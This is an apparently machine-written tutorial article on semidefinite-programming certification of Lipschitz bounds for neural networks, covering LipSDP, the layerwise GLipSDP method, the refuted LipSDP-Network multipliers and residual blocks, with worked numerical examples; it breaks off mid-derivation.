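# Layer-by-layer semidefinite certification of residual networks: how tightness depends on the decision variables kept

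## Lipschitz bounds and the semidefinite program that computes them

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For a neural network $f$ it is the smallest number $L$ that satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x,y,$$

with both lengths measured in the Euclidean norm. Every number at or above the constant is a Lipschitz bound. Such bounds matter for safety because neural networks are often fragile: an attacker can alter a picture by less than a person would notice and get a different answer from an image classifier. Control engineers want them too, since a bound on a neural-network controller limits its gain and helps to prove that the controlled machine stays stable. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation whose constraints concern whole matrices, gives some of the tightest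 bounds that anyone can compute in polynomial time.

For a classifier, a bound turns directly into a guarantee. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest, and its margin $m$ at an input is the winning score minus the runner-up. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$. It moves the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, because that difference is the inner product of the score vector with a vector containing one $1$ and one $-1$, whose length is $\sqrt2$. So the answer cannot change while

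$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, derive it as the distance from the score vector to the nearest boundary between classes. With a margin of 3 and a bound of 10, the radius is about 0.21. If a better method lowers the bound for the same network to 5, the radius doubles. Conservatism, the gap between the certified bound and the true Lipschitz constant, matters because it reduces the certified radius.

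Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. The 2026 survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, therefore reviews methods that estimate the constant or bound it from above.

The cheapest upper bound comes from treating each layer separately. A feedforward network with $l$ hidden layers computes

$$v_0=x,\qquad v_k=\phi(W_kv_{k-1}+b_k)\ \ (k=1,\dots,l),\qquad f(x)=W_{l+1}v_l+b_{l+1},$$

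where the $W_k$ are weight matrices, the $b_k$ are constant offsets called biases, and $\phi$ is the activation function, applied to each entry (each neuron) on its own. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ is the most that $W_k$ can stretch a vector. If the activation never magnifies a difference, then

$$L\le\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_{l+1}\|.$$

Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose, quickly finds the spectral norm of each weight matrix, even in very large networks. But the product of these norms is a loose Lipschitz bound because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. The direction one layer stretches most need not line up with the direction the next stretches most, and the error compounds with depth.

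Luo and colleagues describe sampling methods that scale well and often come close to the true Lipschitz constant but do not certify a bound. They also describe integer programs that are exact for some networks on bounded regions but too slow for all but small networks. Semidefinite relaxations fall between the product bound and the integer programs, since they certify a much tighter bound than the product but require much more computation.

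### Slope restriction

The extra accuracy comes from one fact about activation functions. A function $\phi$ is slope-restricted on $[0,1]$ if every chord of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1:

$$0\le\frac{\phi(a)-\phi(b)}{a-b}\le1\quad\text{for all }a\neq b.$$

The ReLU, $\max(0,a)$, and tanh satisfy this condition. So does the sigmoid, whose maximum slope is only 1/4. GELU and Swish, two smooth variants of the ReLU, do not. Luo and colleagues give their maximum slopes as about 1.13 and 1.1, and both functions decrease over part of the negative axis.

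Take one layer $v=\phi(Wu+b)$ and two different inputs to it. Write $\Delta u$ for the difference between the inputs and $\Delta v$ for the difference between the outputs. The bias cancels, so the signal entering the activations changes by $\Delta z=W\Delta u$. For neuron $i$ there is some slope $s_i$ in $[0,1]$ with $\Delta v_i=s_i\Delta z_i$, and therefore

$$\Delta v_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta v_i)=s_i(1-s_i)\,\Delta z_i^2\ge0.$$

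Multiply this by $2\lambda_i$, for any $\lambda_i\ge0$, and add over the neurons. With the $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, the result is the quadratic constraint on which everything else rests:

$$2\,\Delta v^\top\Lambda\,(W\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge0.$$

$\Lambda$ is the multiplier. Its entries say how heavily each neuron's inequality counts, and any nonnegative choice gives a true statement.

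The spectral-norm product uses less information than this. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that the product requires only a 1-Lipschitz activation, which could have slopes as low as $-1$.

### From a Lipschitz claim to a matrix inequality

Consider a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and write $\rho$ for $L^2$. The claim to prove is that $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta v\|^2\ge0$ for every pair $(\Delta x,\Delta v)$ that the network can produce. Describing exactly which pairs those are is the hard part, so the method gives up on it. It is enough to show that

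$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta v\|^2-2\,\Delta v^\top\Lambda(W_1\Delta x-\Delta v)\ge0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta v$ whatsoever. For pairs that the network really produces, the subtracted term is nonnegative, so adding it back leaves the Lipschitz claim. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. It is also where conservatism enters, because the inequality now has to hold for many pairs that no input could ever cause.

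The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector $(\Delta x,\Delta v)$, so the condition amounts to one about a matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_1&2\Lambda-W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The notation $M\succeq0$ means that $M$ is positive semidefinite, that is, $z^\top Mz\ge0$ for every vector $z$, or equivalently, $M$ has no negative eigenvalue. A matrix with only positive entries can fail this condition. For example, if $M$ is the $2\times2$ matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 2s off it, then $z^\top Mz=-2$ at $z=(1,-1)$.

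The matrix is linear in the unknowns $\rho$ and $\Lambda$, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. Minimising $\rho$ subject to it is a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its global minimum.

A tool called the Schur complement shows what the inequality demands. For a 2-by-2 matrix with $c>0$, completing the square gives

$$ap^2+2bpq+cq^2=c\Big(q+\frac bc\,p\Big)^2+\Big(a-\frac{b^2}{c}\Big)p^2.$$

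Whatever $p$ is, some $q$ makes the first square vanish. So the matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$ is positive semidefinite exactly when $a-b^2/c\ge0$. That leftover number is the Schur complement of $c$. The same holds for blocks: if $C$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, then

$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\B^\top&C\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A-BC^{-1}B^\top\succeq0.$$

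The smaller condition on the right is no weaker than the larger one on the left.

Now take a network with a single neuron, $f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)$. Its matrix has rows $(\rho,\,-3\lambda)$ and $(-3\lambda,\,2\lambda-4)$, and the Schur complement condition is

$$\rho\ge\frac{9\lambda^2}{2\lambda-4},\qquad\lambda>2.$$

At $\lambda=3$ this certifies $\rho=40.5$, or $L\approx6.36$. The best choice is $\lambda=4$, which gives $\rho=36$ and $L=6$, the product of the two weights. Any other $\lambda$ above 2 gives a valid but looser bound. At $\lambda=2$ the corner entry is zero and no $\rho$ works. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes a small error here. It argues that the inequality always has a solution by setting every multiplier to half the squared spectral norm of $W_2$, which is 2 in this example. The conclusion is still correct,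 because any larger value fixes the argument.

The semidefinite program cannot improve on the product bound with one neuron, but it can with two. When $\phi$ is the ReLU, $|x|=\phi(x)+\phi(-x)$, so $W_1$ is the column $(1,-1)$ and $W_2$ is the row $(1,1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. With $\Lambda=I$ and $\rho=1$, the quadratic form equals $(\Delta x-\Delta v_1+\Delta v_2)^2$, which is nonnegative, so the semidefinite program certifies the true constant, $L=1$.

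The previous bound was exact only by luck, and changing one sign makes it loose. The function $\phi(x)-\phi(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1, but the program returns 2. In the network, one of the two neurons is always off, but the program's constraints allow both to have slope 1 at the same time, whatever the choice of $\Lambda$, so the bound cannot fall below 2.

### LipSDP for a deep network

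Fazlyab and colleagues gave the method the name LipSDP. For several hidden layers, the recipe is to subtract one quadratic constraint per layer and require

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_{l+1}\Delta v_l\|^2-\sum_{k=1}^{l}2\,\Delta v_k^\top\Lambda_k(W_k\Delta v_{k-1}-\Delta v_k)\ge0$$

for all $\Delta v_0=\Delta x,\Delta v_1,\dots,\Delta v_l$. With two hidden layers the matrix form is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&0\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\0&-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,$$

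and every further layer adds one more block row and column. The matrix has as many rows as the network has inputs and hidden neurons together. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons that reads MNIST images (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), that makes 1,284 rows and 501 unknowns.

Two versions of LipSDP differ in how much freedom they leave the multipliers:

- LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own $\lambda_i$, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of neurons.
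- LipSDP-Layer ties the multipliers within each layer, $\Lambda_k=\lambda_kI$, which leaves one per layer.

Every solution of LipSDP-Layer is also a solution of LipSDP-Neuron, so tying the multipliers can never lower the bound. It can raise the bound considerably, as a small example shows. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=(\phi(10x_1),\,10\,\phi(x_2))$, whose two neurons share no inputs or outputs. The true constant is 10, and LipSDP-Neuron attains it with multipliers 1 and 100. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for both neurons. The best choice is 50.5, which gives a bound that is also 50.5. The spectral-norm product gives 100.

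That ordering holds in general. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the product bound corresponds to one particular solution of the LipSDP inequality. In the scaling used here, that solution sets $\lambda_k$ to the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers after layer $k$. These multipliers are equal within each layer, so even LipSDP-Layer is never looser than the product bound. This also suggests an alternative that takes less computation than solving the program, which is to set the multipliers by formula and accept whatever bound they certify. ECLipsE-Fast, a method that Syed and Hu generalise, does this layer by layer. It needs only spectral norms, so it doesn't require a semidefinite solver, and its bounds fall between the product bound and LipSDP.

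LipSDP's tightness on trained networks is harder to judge. Fazlyab and colleagues tested five-hidden-layer MNIST classifiers with more than 97% accuracy and found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than the two competing methods that could handle networks of that depth. They also reported that its bounds were very close to the norm of the matrix product $W_{l+1}\cdots W_1$, which they treat as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. However, this norm is not always a lower bound for ReLU networks. For example, the network $\phi(x)-\phi(-x)=x$ has a matrix product of 2 but a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ranking of the methods still holds because all the certified bounds are upper bounds, but LipSDP-Neuron's closeness to the true constant is less firmly established than the paper suggests.

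LipSDP is hard to scale to large networks. For their largest test, with 50,000 hidden neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues cut the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds, which brings back some of the slack that LipSDP had removed. In 2025 Syed and Hu still called scaling LipSDP to very large networks an open research question. One approach uses the zeros in the large matrix. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the inequality splits into smaller ones linked by additional unknowns called junction matrices. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, build on this structure and extend the method to convolutional, pooling and residual layers. Standard transformers have no such global bound because, as Luo and colleagues explain, ordinary dot-product attention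 has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

### The error in the original multipliers

LipSDP originally had a third version, LipSDP-Network, which Fazlyab and colleagues presented as the most accurate, but it is wrong. It was meant to exploit the activation function $\phi$ that all neurons share. If $\phi$ is slope-restricted, the inequality should hold between the values of two different neurons as well as between two values of one neuron. The multiplier could then contain extra terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This would make it a full matrix, with an unknown for every pair of neurons.

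Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted this with two counterexamples small enough to check by hand. One attacks the constraint itself. Take two ReLU neurons, the full matrix $T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$ in place of $\Lambda$, and the signals $(0,1)$ and $(-1.5,0)$. Then $\Delta z=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta v=(0,1)$, and the supposedly nonnegative quantity $2\Delta v^\top T(\Delta z-\Delta v)$ comes to $-3$. (The paper prints $-2$; only the sign matters.)

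The other counterexample attacks the bound. It is the network

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)+\tanh(1-x)-0.5,$$

which follows the cosine to within 0.085 between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Here $W_1$ is the column $(-1,-1)$ and $W_2$ is the row $(-1,1)$. With the same $T$, the product $TW_1$ is zero and $W_2^\top W_2$ equals $T$. The big matrix therefore has only two nonzero blocks, $\rho$ and $2T-T=T$, and it is positive semidefinite for every positive $\rho$. The program would certify a bound of one millionth for a function with slopes near 1.

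*Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) explains the error. Two neurons share the function $\phi$, but a Lipschitz argument is about changes, and the change $\phi(z_i+\Delta z_i)-\phi(z_i)$ depends on the starting point $z_i$, which generally differs from neuron to neuron. The two neurons are therefore generally different functions of the change $\Delta z_i$, so there is no basis for an inequality that compares them.

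Requiring diagonal multipliers fixes this. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already use them and are unaffected, but any bound from LipSDP-Network that uses the pairwise terms is not a certified bound. The later paper *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with a diagonal multiplier and cites the counterexamples as the reason.

Constraints beyond the diagonal ones can be valid if they only need to hold for a specific activation function. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) characterise every quadratic constraint on changes that holds for the ReLU. They show on a small network, which they describe as an academic example, that the additional constraints can tighten the bound. Their closely related description of the constraints on a ReLU layer's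 values involves $2^n$ separate matrix conditions for $n$ neurons, so using it in practice means choosing a manageable subset.

### Residual networks

A residual network consists of blocks of the form

$$y=u+M(u),$$

where $M$, the residual branch, is a short stack of ordinary layers, and the skip connection carries the input $u$ past it unchanged. He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2016. It makes very deep networks much easier to train, and it has since become a standard part of deep architectures.

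The elementary bound for a block follows from the triangle inequality. The output changes by at most the change in $u$ plus the change in $M(u)$, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(u+M(u))\le1+\mathrm{Lip}(M).$$

For a branch with one hidden layer, $M(u)=G\phi(Wu)$, replacing $\mathrm{Lip}(M)$ by its product bound gives a bound of $1+\|G\|\,\|W\|$ for the block. The bounds for successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks whose branches each have constant 1 get a bound of $2^{10}=1024$.

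The triangle-inequality estimate is exact only if a change in the input can move the branch's output in the same direction as the skip connection's, at the branch's full Lipschitz constant. Often the branch opposes the skip connection instead. For example, if $M(u)=-\phi(u)$ with a single ReLU, the block computes $u-\phi(u)=\min(u,0)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Ten such blocks in a row also have constant 1, but the estimate certifies only 1024. The quadratic constraint on the branch's activations retains the direction of the branch's output, which the triangle inequality discards.

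## Certifying a network one layer at a time

LipSDP puts the whole network into one matrix inequality, so supporting a new kind of layer requires deriving a new matrix for the whole network. GLipSDP (general LipSDP), Pauli and colleagues' method for general architectures, uses a separate small inequality for each layer. Supporting residual blocks then takes only one more small inequality.

### Layers as time steps

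Control theorists study systems whose state changes over time. A feedforward network is such a system if we treat the layer number as time and the signal between layers as the state, so that each layer computes the next state from the current one. The analogy is loose, because the state can change size at every layer and the update rule can be completely different. But it lets us use dynamic programming, a standard method that solves a problem with many steps by working backwards from the last one.

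From here on, let $l$ count all the layers, including the final linear one, so that $v_0=x$ and $v_l=f(x)$. Run the network on two inputs at once, and let $V_k(v_k,v_k')$ be the squared difference in the output that a pair of signals after layer $k$ will lead to. $V_k$ is called a value function. Working backwards, with $\mathcal L_k$ for the map that layer $k$ computes,

$$V_l(v_l,v_l')=\|v_l-v_l'\|^2,\qquad V_{k-1}(v,v')=V_k\big(\mathcal L_k(v),\mathcal L_k(v')\big).$$

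The smallest $\rho$ with $V_0(x,x')\le\rho\|x-x'\|^2$ for all pairs of inputs is exactly the square of the Lipschitz constant. In practice this recursion is intractable because the value functions can be complicated. Even for a single ReLU, $V_0(x,x')=(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))^2$ depends on where the inputs are as well as on how far apart they are. It is zero when both inputs are negative and $(x-x')^2$ when both are positive.

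GLipSDP therefore allows only value functions that are quadratic in the difference,

$$V_k=\Delta v_k^\top X_k\,\Delta v_k,$$

where $X_k$ is the junction matrix between layer $k$ and layer $k+1$. It also replaces the equation in the recursion by an inequality. Each layer has to satisfy

$$\Delta v_{k-1}^\top X_{k-1}\Delta v_{k-1}\ \ge\ \Delta v_k^\top X_k\,\Delta v_k,\qquad X_0=\rho I,\quad X_l=I,$$

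for every pair of inputs to that layer. The Lipschitz bound follows by chaining these inequalities:

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2=V_0\ge V_1\ge\dots\ge V_l=\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2.$$

Each link involves one layer and the two junction matrices on either side of it. The solver solves for all the junction matrices together, since each one appears in two inequalities. A larger $X_k$ makes the inequality for layer $k+1$ easier to satisfy and the one for layer $k$ harder.

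### The inequality for each layer

Write $u$ and $X_-$ for the signal and the junction matrix before a layer, and $v$ and $X$ for those after it.

A linear layer $v=Wu+b$ turns a change $\Delta u$ into $W\Delta u$. The requirement is then $\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u\ge\Delta u^\top W^\top XW\Delta u$ for every $\Delta u$, which is the matrix inequality

$$X_--W^\top XW\succeq0.$$

This step loses nothing, because any vector $\Delta u$ can be the difference between two inputs to the layer.

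For a linear layer followed by an activation, $v=\phi(Wu+b)$, the output difference is no longer a fixed function of $\Delta u$. The quadratic constraint from LipSDP, $2\Delta v^\top\Lambda(W\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge0$, takes its place. By the S-procedure it is enough that

$$\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u-\Delta v^\top X\Delta v-2\Delta v^\top\Lambda(W\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge0$$

for all $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$. Collecting the terms gives

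$$\begin{bmatrix}X_-&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

With $X_-=\rho I$ and $X=W_2^\top W_2$, this is the LipSDP inequality for a network with one hidden layer.

The Schur complement shows what the activation costs. If $2\Lambda-X$ is positive definite, the inequality is equivalent to $X_-\succeq W^\top\Lambda(2\Lambda-X)^{-1}\Lambda W$, and a little algebra splits the middle factor in two:

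$$\Lambda(2\Lambda-X)^{-1}\Lambda=X+(X-\Lambda)(2\Lambda-X)^{-1}(X-\Lambda).$$

The first term alone would give the inequality for a linear layer. The second term is the extra amount that $X_-$ has to cover because of the activation. It vanishes only when $X=\Lambda$, which requires $X$ to be diagonal because $\Lambda$ has to be.

For the MNIST network from the previous section, six smaller inequalities replace the single 1,284-row inequality. The first has 884 rows, the next four have 200 each, and the last has 100. But the solver must also find five junction matrices, each with 5,050 free entries, on top of LipSDP's 501 unknowns.

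### Two layers by hand

Take the one-neuron network $f(x)=2\,\phi(3x)$ again, now as two layers: $v_1=\phi(3x)$, then $f(x)=2v_1$. All the matrices are single numbers. Since $X_2=1$, the inequality for the last layer is $X_1-4\ge0$. The first layer requires

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho&-3\lambda\\-3\lambda&2\lambda-X_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\rho\ge\frac{9\lambda^2}{2\lambda-X_1},\quad2\lambda>X_1.$$

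For a given $X_1$, the best multiplier is $\lambda=X_1$, which gives $\rho=9X_1$. The smallest allowed $X_1$ is 4, so $\rho=36$ and $L=6$, which is also LipSDP's answer.

Suppose $\phi$ is the ReLU. For the inputs 1 and 3, the squared differences at the three stages are 4, 36 and 144. Weighting them by 36, 4 and 1 gives 144 each time, so both inequalities in the chain hold with equality. For the inputs $-1$ and 1, the weighted values are 144, 36 and 36. The value drops in the first layer because the ReLU sets the negative input to zero.

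The same method works for more layers. For example, putting $\phi(x/2)$ in front of this network multiplies $\rho$ by $1/4$, so the bound becomes 3. In a chain of single neurons, each junction number is the next one times the squared weight between them, so the bound is always the product of the weights. The method can improve on this product bound only when layers have several neurons, because a junction matrix can then treat some directions differently from others.

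### Why the junctions are matrices

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training networks to satisfy these inequalities, illustrates the effect with the cosine-like network $\tanh(x+1)+\tanh(1-x)-0.5$ from the counterexample to LipSDP-Network. Its weights are the column $W_1=(-1,-1)^\top$ and the row $W_2=(-1,1)$. Both have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2.

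Call the two hidden neurons $a$ and $b$. The last layer requires $X_1\succeq W_2^\top W_2$, and equality gives

$$X_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad V_1=(\Delta a-\Delta b)^2.$$

This junction matrix gives no weight to changes that the two neurons share, which is correct because the output depends only on their difference. With $\Lambda=I$ and $\rho=1$, the quadratic form for the first layer is $(\Delta x+\Delta a+\Delta b)^2$, which is never negative, so the certified bound is 1.

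If $X_1$ is restricted to a multiple of the identity, $cI$, the last layer requires $c\ge2$, the first layer requires $\rho\ge2c$, and the bound goes back up to 2. Letting the two diagonal entries differ doesn't help, because only the off-diagonal entries record that equal changes in $a$ and $b$ cancel.

Geometrically, if the input moves by at most 1, $\Delta v_1$ stays inside the region where $\Delta v_1^\top X_1\Delta v_1\le\rho$. For two neurons and a positive definite $X_1$, that region is an ellipse. If only the first layer's Lipschitz bound is known, the region is a circle wide enough for the worst direction. In LipKernel, Pauli and colleagues draw both regions for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The ellipse gives a bound of 1, while the circle gives almost 2.

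The same idea works for a network inside a feedback loop, where a controller acts on a machine and the machine's state feeds back into the controller. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) splits the large inequality for such a loop into one for the network and one for everything else, joined by three free matrices. The split itself loses nothing. If two of the matrices are multiples of the identity and the third is zero, the result is the small-gain test, an older method that uses only the network's Lipschitz bound. Like the junction matrices in GLipSDP, the free matrices record which directions matter to the next part of the system, which a single number cannot do.

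### Dissipativity

The layerwise inequalities go back to Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), who derived them from dissipativity in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, a paper on networks for signals such as audio and medical time series. Willems (1972) developed the concept of dissipativity for general dynamical systems in *Dissipative dynamical systems part I*.

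An electrical circuit can store energy and turn some of it into heat, but its stored energy cannot grow by more than is supplied from outside. In the general theory, a supply rate measures what flows in and a storage function measures what is inside, though neither has to represent physical energy. A system is dissipative if its storage never rises by more than the supply. In GLipSDP, $V_k$ serves as the storage function, and since nothing is supplied between layers, it can only stay the same or fall.

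The 2022 paper looked at each layer separately. A fully connected layer has no memory, so it stores nothing, and dissipativity just means that the supply is never negative. For the supply, Pauli and colleagues used a general quadratic expression in the changes at the layer's input and output:

$$s(\Delta u,\Delta v)=\Delta v^\top Q\,\Delta v+2\,\Delta v^\top S\,\Delta u+\Delta u^\top R\,\Delta u\ \ge\ 0.$$

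Different matrices express different properties. With $Q=-I$, $S=0$ and $R=L^2I$, the condition says that the layer has Lipschitz bound $L$. With $Q=R=0$ and $S=I$, it says that the output never moves against the input, a property called incremental passivity. A linear layer followed by an activation satisfies the general condition if

$$\begin{bmatrix}R&S^\top-W^\top\Lambda\\S-\Lambda W&2\Lambda+Q\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

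A further inequality has to connect the layers. For two layers it is

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I-R_1&-S_1^\top&0\\-S_1&-Q_1-R_2&-S_2^\top\\0&-S_2&-Q_2-I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Multiplying this matrix on both sides by the stacked differences $(\Delta x,\Delta v_1,\Delta v_2)$ gives $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-s_1-s_2-\|\Delta v_2\|^2\ge0$. The supplies $s_1$ and $s_2$ are nonnegative, so $\|\Delta v_2\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$, which is the Lipschitz bound.

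This version has many unknowns, and the connecting inequality is again as large as the network. To reduce the number of decision variables, Pauli and colleagues set the whole connecting matrix to zero. That forces every $S_k$ to be zero, $R_1=\rho I$, $R_2=-Q_1$ and $Q_2=-I$. Writing $X_k$ for $-Q_k$ turns the supply into

$$s(\Delta u,\Delta v)=\Delta u^\top X_{k-1}\Delta u-\Delta v^\top X_k\,\Delta v,$$

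and the condition on each layer becomes the GLipSDP inequality. (A remark in the GLipSDP paper prints the two matrices the other way round, but $X_{k-1}$ belongs with the input.) A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 20,100 free entries in $Q$, $S$ and $R$, while a junction of that width has 5,050. Setting the connecting matrix to zero is a restriction on the variables and so could have loosened the bound. For fully connected networks it doesn't, as Pauli and colleagues later proved in the GLipSDP paper.

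### Where GLipSDP gives up accuracy

The exact recursion would give the true Lipschitz constant. In the GLipSDP paper, Pauli and colleagues list four relaxations that separate their program from it:

- Quadratic constraints stand in for the activation functions, and for some pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches of it.
- The value functions have to be quadratic in the difference between the two signals.
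- Some types of layer restrict the junction matrices. Convolutional layers use the same small matrix at every pixel, for example, and max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch, need a diagonal one.
- Convolutional layers act on signals that go on forever, although real images have edges.

Only the first two apply to a fully connected network with ordinary activations such as the ReLU or tanh. Its junction matrices can be any symmetric matrices that satisfy the inequalities, and it has no image to extend. GroupSort, an activation that sorts neurons within small groups, is an exception because it restricts the junction matrices in fully connected networks too.

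GLipSDP, like LipSDP, returns 2 instead of 1 for $\phi(x)-\phi(-x)$, and this gap comes entirely from the quadratic constraints. The last layer is linear, so the exact $V_1$ is already quadratic, and using quadratic value functions does not widen the gap. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output.

With more hidden layers, the exact value functions generally stop being quadratic, so the second relaxation can also loosen the bound. It doesn't make the bound looser than LipSDP's, though, because LipSDP also describes the network only through quadratic expressions in the differences. For fully connected networks, the two programs have the same optimal value.

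The third and fourth relaxations can make GLipSDP looser than LipSDP on convolutional networks. A junction matrix must satisfy the restrictions of the layers on both sides, so a max-pooling layer also forces a diagonal matrix on the convolutional layer before it. In the 2022 paper, Pauli and colleagues note that this discards information about the worst-case direction, the loss that doubled the bound in the cosine example. Writing each convolution as an ordinary weight matrix avoids both relaxations, but the matrices become so large that LipSDP runs out of memory on all but very small networks. Treating signals as endless does have the advantage that, for a network made only of convolutions and activations, one computation gives a bound that holds for inputs of every length.

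## A skip connection over one hidden layer

The simplest residual block has one hidden layer in its branch. Writing $r$ for the hidden signal, the block computes

$$r=\phi(W_1u+b_1),\qquad y=u+W_2r+b_2.$$

To certify it, GLipSDP needs an inequality between the junction matrix $X_-$ before the block and the junction matrix $X$ after it, which the GLipSDP paper gives as Lemma 12. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) had already used the same argument in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* to determine when a single layer has Lipschitz bound 1, the case $X_-=X=I$. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) extends their condition to longer branches.

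### Deriving the inequality

Run the block on two inputs. The biases cancel, so the output changes by

$$\Delta y=\Delta u+W_2\Delta r.$$

As for any other layer, the requirement is $\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u\ge\Delta y^\top X\Delta y$. Substituting for $\Delta y$ turns the right-hand side into

$$\Delta u^\top X\Delta u+2\,\Delta u^\top XW_2\,\Delta r+\Delta r^\top W_2^\top XW_2\,\Delta r.$$

The hidden layer satisfies the usual quadratic constraint, $2\Delta r^\top\Lambda(W_1\Delta u-\Delta r)\ge0$. By the S-procedure it is enough that

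$$\Delta u^\top X_-\Delta u-\Delta y^\top X\Delta y-2\Delta r^\top\Lambda(W_1\Delta u-\Delta r)\ge0$$

for all $\Delta u$ and $\Delta r$. The terms containing $\Delta u$ twice add up to $X_--X$, and those containing $\Delta r$ twice add up to $2\Lambda-W_2^\top XW_2$. The mixed terms come from two places, the expansion of $\Delta y$ and the quadratic constraint. Together they give Lemma 12:

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_--X&-W_1^\top\Lambda-XW_2\\-\Lambda W_1-W_2^\top X&2\Lambda-W_2^\top XW_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

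For the same two layers without the skip connection, the top-left block would be $X_-$ and the off-diagonal blocks would have no $XW_2$ terms. The important new term, $XW_2$, comes from the cross term $2\Delta u^\top XW_2\Delta r$, which is positive when the branch reinforces the skipped signal and negative when the branch cancels it. The triangle inequality replaces this cross term with its largest possible value, which amounts to assuming that the branch always reinforces the signal.

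In the matrix, $XW_2$ is added to $W_1^\top\Lambda$. If the weights out of the hidden layer point the same way as the weights into it, the sum is large and $X_-$ has to be large to compensate. If they point in opposite directions, the terms partly cancel and a smaller $X_-$ is enough.

Araujo and colleagues point out that this kind of block has the form of a Lur'e system, a linear system connected to a memoryless nonlinearity, and that control theorists have studied such systems since the 1940s.

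### One input and one hidden neuron

Let all the matrices be single numbers, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and write $a=w_1w_2$ for the gain of the branch when its neuron is fully on. With $X=1$ and $X_-=\rho$, Lemma 12 becomes

$$(\rho-1)(2\lambda-w_2^2)\ge(w_1\lambda+w_2)^2,\qquad\rho\ge1,\quad2\lambda\ge w_2^2.$$

If $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, then $a=-1$ and, for a ReLU without biases, the block is the earlier example $\min(u,0)$. The right-hand side of the condition is $(\lambda-1)^2$. At $\lambda=1$ it is zero, so $\rho=1$ is enough. At $\lambda=2$ the condition is $3(\rho-1)\ge1$, which certifies only $L\approx1.15$.

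If $w_2=1$ instead, then $a=1$ and the right-hand side is $(\lambda+1)^2$, which is nonzero for every admissible $\lambda$. The best choice is $\lambda=2$, giving $\rho=4$ and $L=2$. This bound is exact because $u+\phi(u)$ doubles positive inputs.

For general weights, put $\lambda=w_2^2\mu$ and divide by $w_2^2$. The weights then enter only through $a$:

$$\rho\ge1+\frac{(1+a\mu)^2}{2\mu-1},\qquad\mu>\tfrac12.$$

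With $t=2\mu-1$, the fraction equals

$$\frac14\left(\frac{(a+2)^2}{t}+a^2t\right)+\frac{a(a+2)}2.$$

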